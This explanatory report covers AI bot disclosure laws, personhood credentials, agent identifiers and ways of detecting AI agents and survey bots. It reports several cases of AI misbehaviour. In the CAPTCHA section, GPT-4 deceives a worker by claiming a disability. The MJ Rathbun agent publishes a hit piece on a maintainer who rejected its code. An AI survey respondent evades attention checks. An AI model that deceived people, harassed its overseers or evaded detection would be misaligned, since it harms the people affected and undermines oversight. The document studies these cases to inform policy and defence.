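*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve state companion bot laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. New York, California and Hawaii already enforce theirs. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen) says the duty falls on whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, even if another company built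 the model.

One notice that a chatbot is an AI may not be enough in a relationship that lasts for months. New York requires a notice at the start of each session and another after every three hours of continued use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Some other states require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Reminders would be of limited use if the chatbot then insisted it was human. Washington requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

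Most of these laws cover only chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship across conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. But every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions, so the laws often won't apply to a shop's customer service bot. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue for damages set by statute (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

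H.R. 9915 is mainly a response to crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and collect their content, often for AI companies. The bill would forbid using a bot that has not disclosed its identity and purpose if this is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. The bot would have to send an accurate user-agent string, the line of text by which a program identifies itself to a website, and state what its operator plans to do with the content. The bill would also forbid intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, points out that this second ban doesn't depend on harm to a website.

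The second ban might have applied to the Zurich accounts. Reddit supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of its sponsors. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July 2026 and was still there in late September. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version in November, with a letter of support from 131 organisations (Editor and Publisher, *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*, 2026). The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment.

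### Operators who stay silent

The obvious objection to these rules is that the operators whom overseers most need to identify have the most reason to keep quiet about their bots. A company that books restaurant tables loses little by announcing its bot. But someone who uses a chatbot to pose as a lonely widow and ask for money can't disclose it without ruining the fraud, which works only if the victim believes the widow is real.

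*Stop the Bad Bots*, a San Saba News opinion piece in favour of H.R. 9915, inadvertently makes the same point. It describes foreign actors who hijack home devices so that their bots' traffic appears to come from ordinary households, and says publishers can't keep up. It then recommends a law that requires bots to identify themselves, but people who already hijack devices to disguise their bots are unlikely to start sending honest user-agent strings.

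A disclosure rule also changes the pool of accounts that moderators have to search. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them bots, and its detector flags 95% of bots and 5% of people. It flags 950 bots and 450 people, so 68% of its flags are right. If a rule leads 900 of the bots to label themselves, the detector flags 95 of the remaining 100 bots and the same 450 people, so only 17% of its flags are right. The moderators are still better off, with 900 fewer bots to find and no more people wrongly flagged, but the remaining bots are probably run by the people with the worst intentions. If those bots also imitate people well, the detector will catch fewer than 95% of them.

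Defenders of disclosure rules can reply that the law already deals with conduct that is hard to see. A tax inspector cannot tell by looking at a restaurant whether its owner hides income, so she compares the books with bank records, audits a sample of businesses and listens to former employees. The penalties are high enough to worry even owners she never visits. The operator of a hidden bot may also leave evidence, such as server logs, payments to a model provider, or a programmer who knows what the software does.

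New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act is an attempt to use such evidence. The legislature passed it in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by mid-October. Under the act, news publishers could subpoena internet service providers and other intermediaries for a suspected operator's identity without first filing a lawsuit (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg 2026, in *Web Scraping Digest*). H.R. 9915 gives publishers no comparable power, but it allows the government six years to sue, which gives an employee time to leave and talk.

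The Zurich researchers volunteered the decisive evidence themselves, but an operator with more to lose would not have.

### Whether a fine can outweigh the gain

Which side is right depends on whether the expected fine outweighs the gain from hiding a bot. An operator who cares only about money will hide a bot if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The maximum fine in H.R. 9915 is $53,000. If hiding a bot is worth $5,000, a figure invented for illustration, that fine deters the operator once the chance of paying it exceeds 5,000/53,000, or about 9.4%.

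In the worst case for inspection, a bot's total variation distance from human users is 0, so no detector can do better than guessing. A regulator willing to fine one innocent person in 1,000 would then catch at most one bot in 1,000 by inspection.

| Operator and evidence | Gain from hiding | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, inspection alone | $5,000 | 0.1% | $53 |
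| Small company, with logs, audits and tips | $5,000 | 10% | $5,300 |
| Anonymous operator abroad | $5,000 | 0.5% | $265 |
| Large company, one violation | $1 million | 10% | $5,300 |
| Large company, 500 violations | $1 million | 10% | $2.65 million |

With logs, audits and tips, the rule deters the small company even though nobody could recognise its bot. The rule can therefore be enforced without telling bots apart from humans when the operator keeps records, employs people and has assets that a court can reach. However, the expected penalty is only slightly larger than the gain from breaking the rule, so the company would no longer be deterred if courts usually imposed less than the maximum.

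The same rule barely affects anonymous operators. If an operator stands to gain $5,000 and has a 0.5% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $1 million to deter them, and an operator whom nobody can find will not pay a fine of any size. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no colleagues to report her and leaves no billing records with a model provider. The objection holds in such cases, because inspection may be the only way to find the bot.

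For the large company, the outcome depends on how a court counts violations. Martinez and colleagues raise this problem with New York's bill, which sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per day for each violation without specifying whether a violation is a single visit or a day of crawling. H.R. 9915 does not define a violation either. A company might reasonably treat one $53,000 fine as a cost of doing business, but not a separate fine for each of 500 accounts.

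### The case for hidden bots

Some people have good reasons to disguise their bots. Reporters at The Markup, a non-profit news site, suspected that Amazon ranked its own brands above competitors with better ratings, so they disguised their crawlers as ordinary Firefox browsers to get the same search results as a shopper. EFF cites this investigation and one by ProPublica, which simulated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. If such a crawler had to be identified as a bot, the company could block it or show it different results. Brown similarly describes a researcher who sends requests from several locations to learn whether a shop charges some people more.

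These investigations are a form of oversight, and they increasingly examine algorithms. A disclosure rule without exceptions could help people identify the bots that companies send out, but it could also hinder investigations into what companies' own systems do.

H.R. 9915 might allow The Markup's method. A few thousand careful requests would hardly strain Amazon's servers, although the company might argue that an embarrassing article was likely to "impair" its commercial operation. A journalist who used an AI agent built on a language model for the same work would be at greater legal risk, because the ban on posing as a human user in connection with generative AI applies even if no harm is likely.

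Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, accept that badly configured or malicious crawlers can slow websites down or take them offline. EFF argues that the problem is overaggressive crawling, which websites can limit by technical means without learning who is responsible. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, illustrate this with a company that discloses its identity and then visits a news site 10,000 times a minute. The company would comply with New York's bill, while a journalist who crawled the site anonymously might not. One of the two writers works for the Internet Archive, which uses crawlers to preserve web pages but also suffers from abusive bots, as the Internet Archive (2026) acknowledges.

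Publishers want crawlers to carry honest labels so that they can decide whom to block, though an honest label does not make a crawler harmless. A limit on each visitor's requests is hard to enforce against an operator who spreads them over thousands of household connections. Identifying the source lets a site add up all the requests that come from it. For that, the site would not need to know whether the source was a human or a machine, or the purpose of the requests.

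American disclosure laws also face a constitutional problem. EFF (2018) opposed California's original bill because it would compel speech and because enforcing it could unmask anonymous people accused of being bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that requiring labels in every case would also affect harmless automation such as voice-to-text programs. Bailey and Vartanian apply a similar argument to reading. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before receiving certain political publications.

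In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought the bill was possibly unconstitutional and too broad, since it would have covered artistic work that nobody takes as fact. California's final bot law avoids some of these problems by covering only deception about sales and votes, but it therefore misses many bots.

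A legislature could protect investigators by letting them register a crawler with a regulator or court instead of announcing it to the company they are studying. The company would see an ordinary visitor, and the regulator could still find the operator if the crawler did damage. The record would have to prove that someone is accountable for the crawler without naming them publicly.

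## Credentials for people and identifiers for AI agents

A disclosure rule works only if operators obey it. Websites that do not want to depend on operators have long tested their visitors, usually with a CAPTCHA, such as a picture of distorted letters to type out. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer sets the puzzle and marks the answer, so the website needs a task that computers can check but cannot solve.

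### The bet behind CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs depend on some tasks staying easy for people and hard for machines. Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford, who set out the idea in 2003, thought it would be useful whether or not the puzzles held up. Either the puzzles would keep bots out, or somebody would write a program that solved them and so make progress on a hard problem in AI. The second outcome occurred. Models that process images as well as text can solve many of the puzzles, and it is getting harder to invent one that every person can do easily and no model can.

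Bots got past CAPTCHAs even before that. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes how automated scripts send the puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. In testing, a version of GPT-4 that could not process images pretended to have a disability to persuade a suspicious worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

A CAPTCHA can still be worth using if it makes abuse unprofitable. At half a cent per puzzle, an operator would pay $50 to open 10,000 accounts, which might deter someone who expected to earn less than that from them. But cheaper models lower that price, and a website that responds with harder puzzles turns away more people. CAPTCHAs fit the third premise of the necessity argument well, because they identify bots by an observable difference in behaviour and stop working when that difference disappears.

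### Counting people without an authority

Even with a perfect CAPTCHA, a forum could not count the people using it, because one person can solve ten puzzles and open ten accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack when someone uses it to pose as many participants. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why such attacks are so hard to prevent.

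Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through messages and have no authority they all trust. To check that two accounts belong to different parties, a member has to set a task that one party could not do for both, such as a long calculation. The calculation must be easy enough for the honest member with the weakest computer. If a cheap phone can finish it in a minute, someone who rents the computing power of 500 such phones can finish it for 500 accounts in the same minute.

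All the accounts also have to do the calculation at the same time, or a single phone could do it for any number of accounts, one after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three members are enough to admit someone, an attacker who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many parties, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they coordinate. This holds whether or not AI is involved. Adler and colleagues mention the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments that the U.S. Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality in 2017, which came from far cruder software than today's. Language models make the problem worse by doing most of the writing for each false persona.

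### How a personhood credential works

An authority can check people offline, where posing as a thousand of them is much harder. Adler and colleagues propose that governments, companies or other institutions issue personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. The proposal relies on two things that AI systems cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world, and forge well-designed cryptographic proofs. A typical system would work like this:

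1. An applicant shows the issuer that she is a person who has not already had a credential from it. The issuer might check her passport, scan her iris, or rely on other members who vouch for her.
2. Her phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes on the issuer's list of valid credentials.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone proves that it holds the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which.
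4. The phone also combines her credential with the forum's name to calculate a number, which acts as her pseudonym there. The same credential always gives the same number on that forum and an unrelated number on any other site.
5. After some time the credential expires, and she has to renew it.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour to a friend who cannot see the difference. The friend holds one in each hand behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them and asks whether he swapped. Someone who sees the colours will always answer correctly, while someone guessing would get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still does not know which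 is red. A phone does something similar with mathematics, usually in a single message.

The number in the fourth step lets a forum limit accounts without learning anyone's name. If someone tries to join twice, the forum sees the same number both times, and if moderators ban her, they can refuse that number. Two sites couldn't connect her accounts by comparing their records. The issuer can't trace the accounts either. It can refuse her a second credential by recording that her passport has been used to enrol, without recording which key she received.

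If Reddit had allowed one account per credential during the Zurich study, the thirteen accounts still active when the r/changemyview moderators learned of the study would have required thirteen credentials. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. With three issuers, five willing people could have supplied all thirteen, so the rule might only have inconvenienced the researchers. But an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would have needed more than 3,300 people.

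### Whether the person is typing

The proof shows that somebody enrolled and that their key was used, but not that this person is typing. A holder can open an account and let an AI agent run it, and the forum would receive the same proof.

Adler and colleagues accept this but reply that credentials still limit the scale of deception. A scammer who hands his one verified dating profile to an AI will fool fewer people than one who runs hundreds of profiles, and the site can ban him when it catches him. They suggest that sites wanting to forbid delegation altogether look for signs of AI behaviour, such as an account that is active at all hours.

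The third premise is therefore false for the question of who holds a credential, but true for the question of who wrote a particular comment. However humanlike AI becomes, a forum can still check that an account has an enrolled person's credential, because the issuer created that difference by giving keys only to people it enrolled. The forum still has to rely on inspection to find out whether that person or her software wrote the comment.

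People might also sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one per person keeps the supply small and makes people reluctant to sell, since they would lose their own access. This argument works well against outright sale but less well against renting. Because each site sees a separate pseudonym, someone who never uses Reddit gives up nothing by letting a stranger open an account there with her credential, and she could do the same on every other site she doesn't use. Expiry dates help only if sites periodically ask for a fresh proof. Still, an operator would need a new person for each account, which would probably cost far more than a solved CAPTCHA.

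### Exclusion, issuers and privacy

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A credential based on passports would exclude many of them, including refugees. Tobin South, a co-author of the paper, added in MIT's *3 Questions* that enrolling in person could be frightening where the political situation makes the trip dangerous. In response to such concerns, Adler and colleagues mainly propose offering several ways to enrol and using credentials for optional extras instead of basic services. They also argue that doing nothing would harm people too, because websites that cannot recognise people may start to treat every stranger as suspect or demand full identification.

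Issuers would have considerable power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, making their posts look less credible. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and these would be hard to detect because, to protect real holders' privacy, nobody can trace a key to a person. Outside auditors might find them by comparing the number of keys with the enrolment records. If there are several issuers, someone rejected by one can try another, but each additional issuer also lets every swindler open one more account.

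The privacy guarantee covers only the credential. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a language model may recognise their prose, as Desai and colleagues found. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest site might trick people into uploading identity documents by telling them they need to renew their credential.

### World's iris scans

The largest working system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb and has offered them cryptocurrency in return. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World. *Personhood credentials* had three corresponding authors, two of them at OpenAI, but it does not endorse World or assess whether the system meets the paper's requirements. Governments can also issue these credentials, and British Columbia in Canada already offers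 a similar one.

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to the company's own count, reported in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. Higher totals usually include people who have the app but have never been scanned. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity* reported nearly 40 million app users in January but just over 17 million verified people.

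Tinder users in Japan and the United States can use World to show that a real person is behind their profile, and musicians can reserve concert tickets for verified people. In October, World added checks for banks, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. That month it also made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users still need an Orb to prove they are unique people, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Coinlive reports that World plans to concentrate on a few places, such as San Francisco, New York, and parts of Germany and Japan, and to shrink its physical presence elsewhere. Many people will therefore be able to download the app but have no Orb nearby.

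Regulators have objected to the scans. Fortune (2025) reported bans in Spain and Hong Kong. It also reported the company's statement that it stores no biometric data and leaves the verification information on the holder's phone. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* reported that Thai authorities ordered World in November 2025 to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and stop operating in the country. A system that allows one credential per iris has to compare each new scan with earlier ones, so somebody must keep at least a code derived from every iris.

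### Labels for agents

Another approach is to label AI instead of requiring credentials from people. A watermark can label text, but not actions such as booking a flight. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would cover actions too, for instance by accompanying each request that an agent sends to an airline's website.

They also propose real-time monitoring, which means analysing an agent's activity as it happens so that someone can step in. Activity logs would keep a record for later. Suppose many companies use agents to screen, interview and hire staff. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, and a bias might show only when somebody compares thousands of them. Real-time monitoring would probably miss it, but logs would preserve the evidence.

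Who can monitor an agent depends on how it runs. An airline sees only the requests an agent sends to its website, while a company that runs agents for its customers can see everything those agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest that when people run agents themselves on rented computers, the firm supplying the computers could help with oversight. There is no such firm when people run agents on their own computers at home. The researchers also warn that this information could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so they recommend more study before anyone adopts the measures.

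An identifier is of little use if others can copy it. H.R. 9915 would require bots to send a user-agent string, which is plain text that any program can fake. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed a more secure method called Web Bot Auth. The company behind an agent publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key, and websites use the public key to check the signatures. Each signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI started signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way the same year, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a group to work on the method.

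Such a signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer sent it. Standards that connect an agent to its principal are less advanced. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wants people to be able to present credentials directly or through their agents, and OpenAI has joined its board.

In March 2026, World released AgentKit, a tool that lets people who have been verified as unique humans delegate that proof to an agent. Snow (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that this helps bots "borrow a person's humanity". A website then learns that it is dealing with an agent and that a unique person is behind it, but not who that person is. Adler and colleagues had suggested using credentials this way because a site that suspends one badly behaved agent could also refuse the same person's other agents.

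### What a missing label means

Certifying people and labelling agents have opposite effects on anyone who has no label.

| Who is acting | If people have credentials | If agents have labels |
|---|---|---|
| A person who enrolled | Accepted as a person | Accepted as a person |
| A person who cannot or will not enrol | Suspected of being a bot | Accepted as a person |
| An agent whose operator follows the rules | No credential, unless its principal delegates one | Known to be an agent |
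| An agent whose operator hides it | Suspected, unless it uses someone's credential | Passes as a person |

Suppose 80% of the people on the earlier forum, which has 9,000 people and 1,000 bots, get credentials, and operators borrow credentials for 50 of the bots. That leaves 1,800 people and 950 bots without credentials, so blocking every account without one would shut out almost two people for every bot. If the forum instead relied on labels for AI agents and 900 of the bots carried them, it would shut out nobody, but 100 hidden bots would remain among the 9,000 people. Those bots might become more convincing, since readers could come to assume that every unlabelled account is human.

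Adler and colleagues expect that, even if credentials are voluntary, people will conclude that an agent without one has something to hide, because an agent with a trustworthy principal gains by proving it. World, which would benefit from this, has argued that websites may block agents that can't show there is a person behind them.

The same reasoning applies to people, and it weakens the suggestion that credentials could remain optional. Once most members of a forum have credentials, readers may dismiss a refugee without papers as a bot, even though she has nothing to hide and would enrol if she could.

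### An agent whose operator nobody knew

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from. The AI agent using the account, MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping", as 404 Media reported. Shambaugh estimated in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

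It was easy to tell that the agent was a bot, because its own website described it as one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the proposed code "clearly AI generated". He also noticed that the account's profile contained the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous agents themselves. Shambaugh recognised the agent and rejected its code, so Matplotlib's rule about AI worked as intended.

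But Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible for the attack. A few days later, he wrote that no one had yet claimed ownership of the agent. On r/changemyview, by contrast, users did not suspect an AI, but the moderators could complain to the researchers' university once the researchers had identified themselves.

The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh but remained anonymous. They called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional". They had switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

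Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own initiative, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The last possibility is plausible. He cites an early estimate by Tsinghua University researchers that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent's full activity logs might settle the question, but Shambaugh could see only what it did in public.

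The answer would affect how much the operator was to blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. In all three cases, though, the same unknown person was responsible. Shambaugh never learned the operator's name, but he was still able to ask them to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive. Suing the operator would have required knowing who they were.

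Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI, so labeling it as one would have given him no new information. GitHub, which hosts Matplotlib's code, could have used a personhood credential to stop the operator from registering more agents. But Shambaugh still would not have known the operator's name, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a credential alone does not identify an agent's principal. AgentKit, which now supports OpenClaw according to Unchained, has the same limitation.

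A possible compromise would work like car number plates. Anyone can read a plate, but in many countries only the authorities and people with a valid reason can find out who owns the car. GitHub could similarly give each agent a public number, keep its principal's name on file, and reveal the name only to a court. But it could not require this of agents alone, because an operator could avoid the rule by registering the agent's account as a person's. GitHub would have to collect a name from everyone who opened an account, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

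## Anomaly detection when AI behaviour looks normal

An overseer can rely on labels, credentials and registered names only if someone has issued them. Without them, an overseer can still watch what an account does and investigate anything unusual. Anomaly detection automates this by flagging behaviour that differs from a baseline assumed to be normal.

Banks, websites and survey companies usually take their baseline for normal behaviour from people. An alarm based on it can pick out AI only while AI behaves differently from people, as the third premise of the necessity argument assumes. The developer of an AI model can instead take the baseline from the model, by recording how it works internally in cases the developer trusts. An alarm based on those records could go off even if the model behaved exactly as a person would.

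### A baseline of human behaviour

A bank might score each session on its website by how fast the customer moves between pages, how much she transfers and how many new accounts she pays. It then calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of its human customers' scores. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the bank investigates any session that scores more than three standard deviations above the human average.

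| Who is acting | Average score, in standard deviations above the human average | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.135% |
| Agents that behave differently from people | 2 | 15.9% |
| Agents that match people | 0 | 0.135% |

The threshold flags agents in the second row only if they score at least one standard deviation above their own group's average, which 15.9% do. The other 84% pass, even though the two groups are far apart, with a total variation distance of about 0.68. A threshold halfway between the two averages would catch 84% of these agents, but it would also flag 15.9% of people, and few banks would want to investigate that many customers.

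If agents' anomaly scores match people's, no threshold will flag agents more often than people. To tell them apart, the bank would have to measure something else, such as how the mouse moves. The alarm can still help detect theft, because if an agent that normally behaves like a customer starts emptying a pensioner's account, its score may rise as much as a human thief's would.

### When agents become ordinary customers

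More people now send agents to shop and bank for them. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that the share of searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Arkose Labs, a bot-protection company, reported that more than 65% of its customers encountered agents on logins, registrations, checkouts and similar transactions between July and September. In 97.7% of the legitimate sessions, the agents gave no verified disclosure of their identity, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*.

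These agents are a problem for systems designed around people. Payment Expert (2026) explains that banks' defences against money laundering assume that a person is behind every transaction. Their rules set thresholds based on human behaviour, and investigators compare a customer's activity with her past behaviour or that of similar customers.

Suppose that 10% of the bank's sessions come from agents with the higher scores, and that nearly all of them are paying their principals' bills. If the bank keeps its human baseline, a million sessions will produce about 1,200 flags for people and 15,900 for agents. Agents would account for 93% of the flags, and investigators who kept finding routine bill payments might stop looking carefully.

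The bank could instead recalculate its average and standard deviation from all its traffic. Agents would then raise both numbers, which would raise the threshold.

| Share of sessions from agents | Threshold, in the original standard deviations | Share of agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 15.9% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 30% | 4.7 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 5.2 | 0.06% |

The higher threshold also makes human criminals harder to catch. A thief with a score of 3.5 would have set off the original alarm, but not once agents made up a tenth of the traffic.

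A separate baseline for agents would avoid both problems, but the bank would need to know which sessions came from agents and have examples of agents behaving well. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* acknowledges that there is no baseline yet for "normal" agent behaviour, because the data used to train current fraud models contain no agent customers. FICO sells such models, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. An agent may also pass a task through a chain of other agents, so that the session the bank sees is several steps removed from the customer's instruction. Reuters reports that a group of banks including NatWest and Bank of America wants policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction.

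### Typing, scrolling and mouse movements

Websites can also look for agents by how they operate a browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and take part in a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse use reliably separated the agents from the students and from one another. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

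A detector may miss agents because its designers never gave it a category for them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to classify sessions as human or bot, then showed them sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four labelled 30% to 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their classifiers detected every agent session, even after the agent's pointer movements were replaced with recorded human ones.

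Claude controlled the browser through a program called Playwright, which does not produce the stream of tiny movements that a physical mouse does. The classifiers detected this difference rather than anything about how Claude thinks, so the difference could remain as AI becomes more capable, or disappear with a software update unrelated to AI. The perfect score is also probably too optimistic. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, read web pages and did other tasks, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. *FP-Agent* avoids this problem but cautions that future agents may behave more like people.

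### AI respondents in online surveys

Online surveys often pay people about a dollar, which gives them a reason to have an AI agent answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to see whether the usual checks would catch it. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to expose careless people and simple bots. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of π, the AI respondent typed 17 every time.

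The AI's answers also suited the person it was imitating. When asked for the capitals of the American states, it got 30% right as someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% right as someone with a postgraduate degree. Its overall average of 75% was too high for ordinary Americans, so a researcher might have noticed an anomaly across hundreds of respondents without being able to fault any one of them. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

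*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that getting through one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a survey platform. Platforms such as Prolific track each member's identity, devices and behaviour over time and look for unusual patterns across the whole membership. An AI agent would have to build a credible history without being flagged. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the objection is reasonable because Westwood did not test his AI respondent under those conditions.

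The best measurement so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tried twelve tests for AI on 211 people who took a survey in person, so they were known to be human. Some tests were useless because agents passed them, and others were misleading because more than 16% of the people failed. The researchers kept five that people rarely failed and agents often did. These were an automatic CAPTCHA and checks for unnatural typing, answers beyond most people's abilities, and obedience to instructions in transparent text that people could not see.

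| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific members | 6.0% |
| Members of five other platforms | 8.6% to 19.6% |
| Workers on MTurk, reached through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents designed by experts who did not know the tests | 100% |
| An agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% of the four it attempted |

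Failing a test does not prove that a respondent was an AI, because people at home can also fail by looking up answers or pasting text. The 6.0% failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. The 41% rate on MTurk is much harder to explain without AI, although that sample had only 100 respondents. Fully autonomous agents using an expanded version of Westwood's instructions failed every time, so the newer tests are better than those his AI respondent passed. The tests caught only 67% of runs in which a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

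The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But a government that wanted to distort a poll might spend $6,230 on a thousand responses, and the price will fall as models get cheaper. Detection also depends heavily on keeping the tests secret. Experts who did not know the tests failed to get a single agent through, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing them.

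Undetected agents can change what a survey finds. The researchers asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, and those who passed rated it 1.04. MTurk workers seemed far more tolerant of the practice than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

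People who ask a chatbot for help with a few questions are harder to notice than agents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times at which they took part in studies, rather than trying to detect AI from their answers. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the share had not risen in more than three years. Nearly all of the assisted submissions passed as normal. Workers were paid for 99.6% of them, including all 60 for which the instructions were known to forbid AI and a payment decision was on record. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because many of the workers also used other chatbots.

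Another 2026 study found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies but in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things, but the choice of platform made a large difference in each.

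Sometimes the clearest sign of AI activity is in the responses as a whole. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey whose organisers expected about 60 responses and had received 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week, the number jumped to 2,334, so the organisers could see that something was wrong before judging any individual answer. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

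A respondent's answers can also reveal more together than separately. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. Existing text detectors did little better than guessing. But people skipped optional questions and mixed one-word answers with long ones, while the agents skipped fewer questions and their answers varied less in length. A detector that combined four such patterns raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 28% of the agents.

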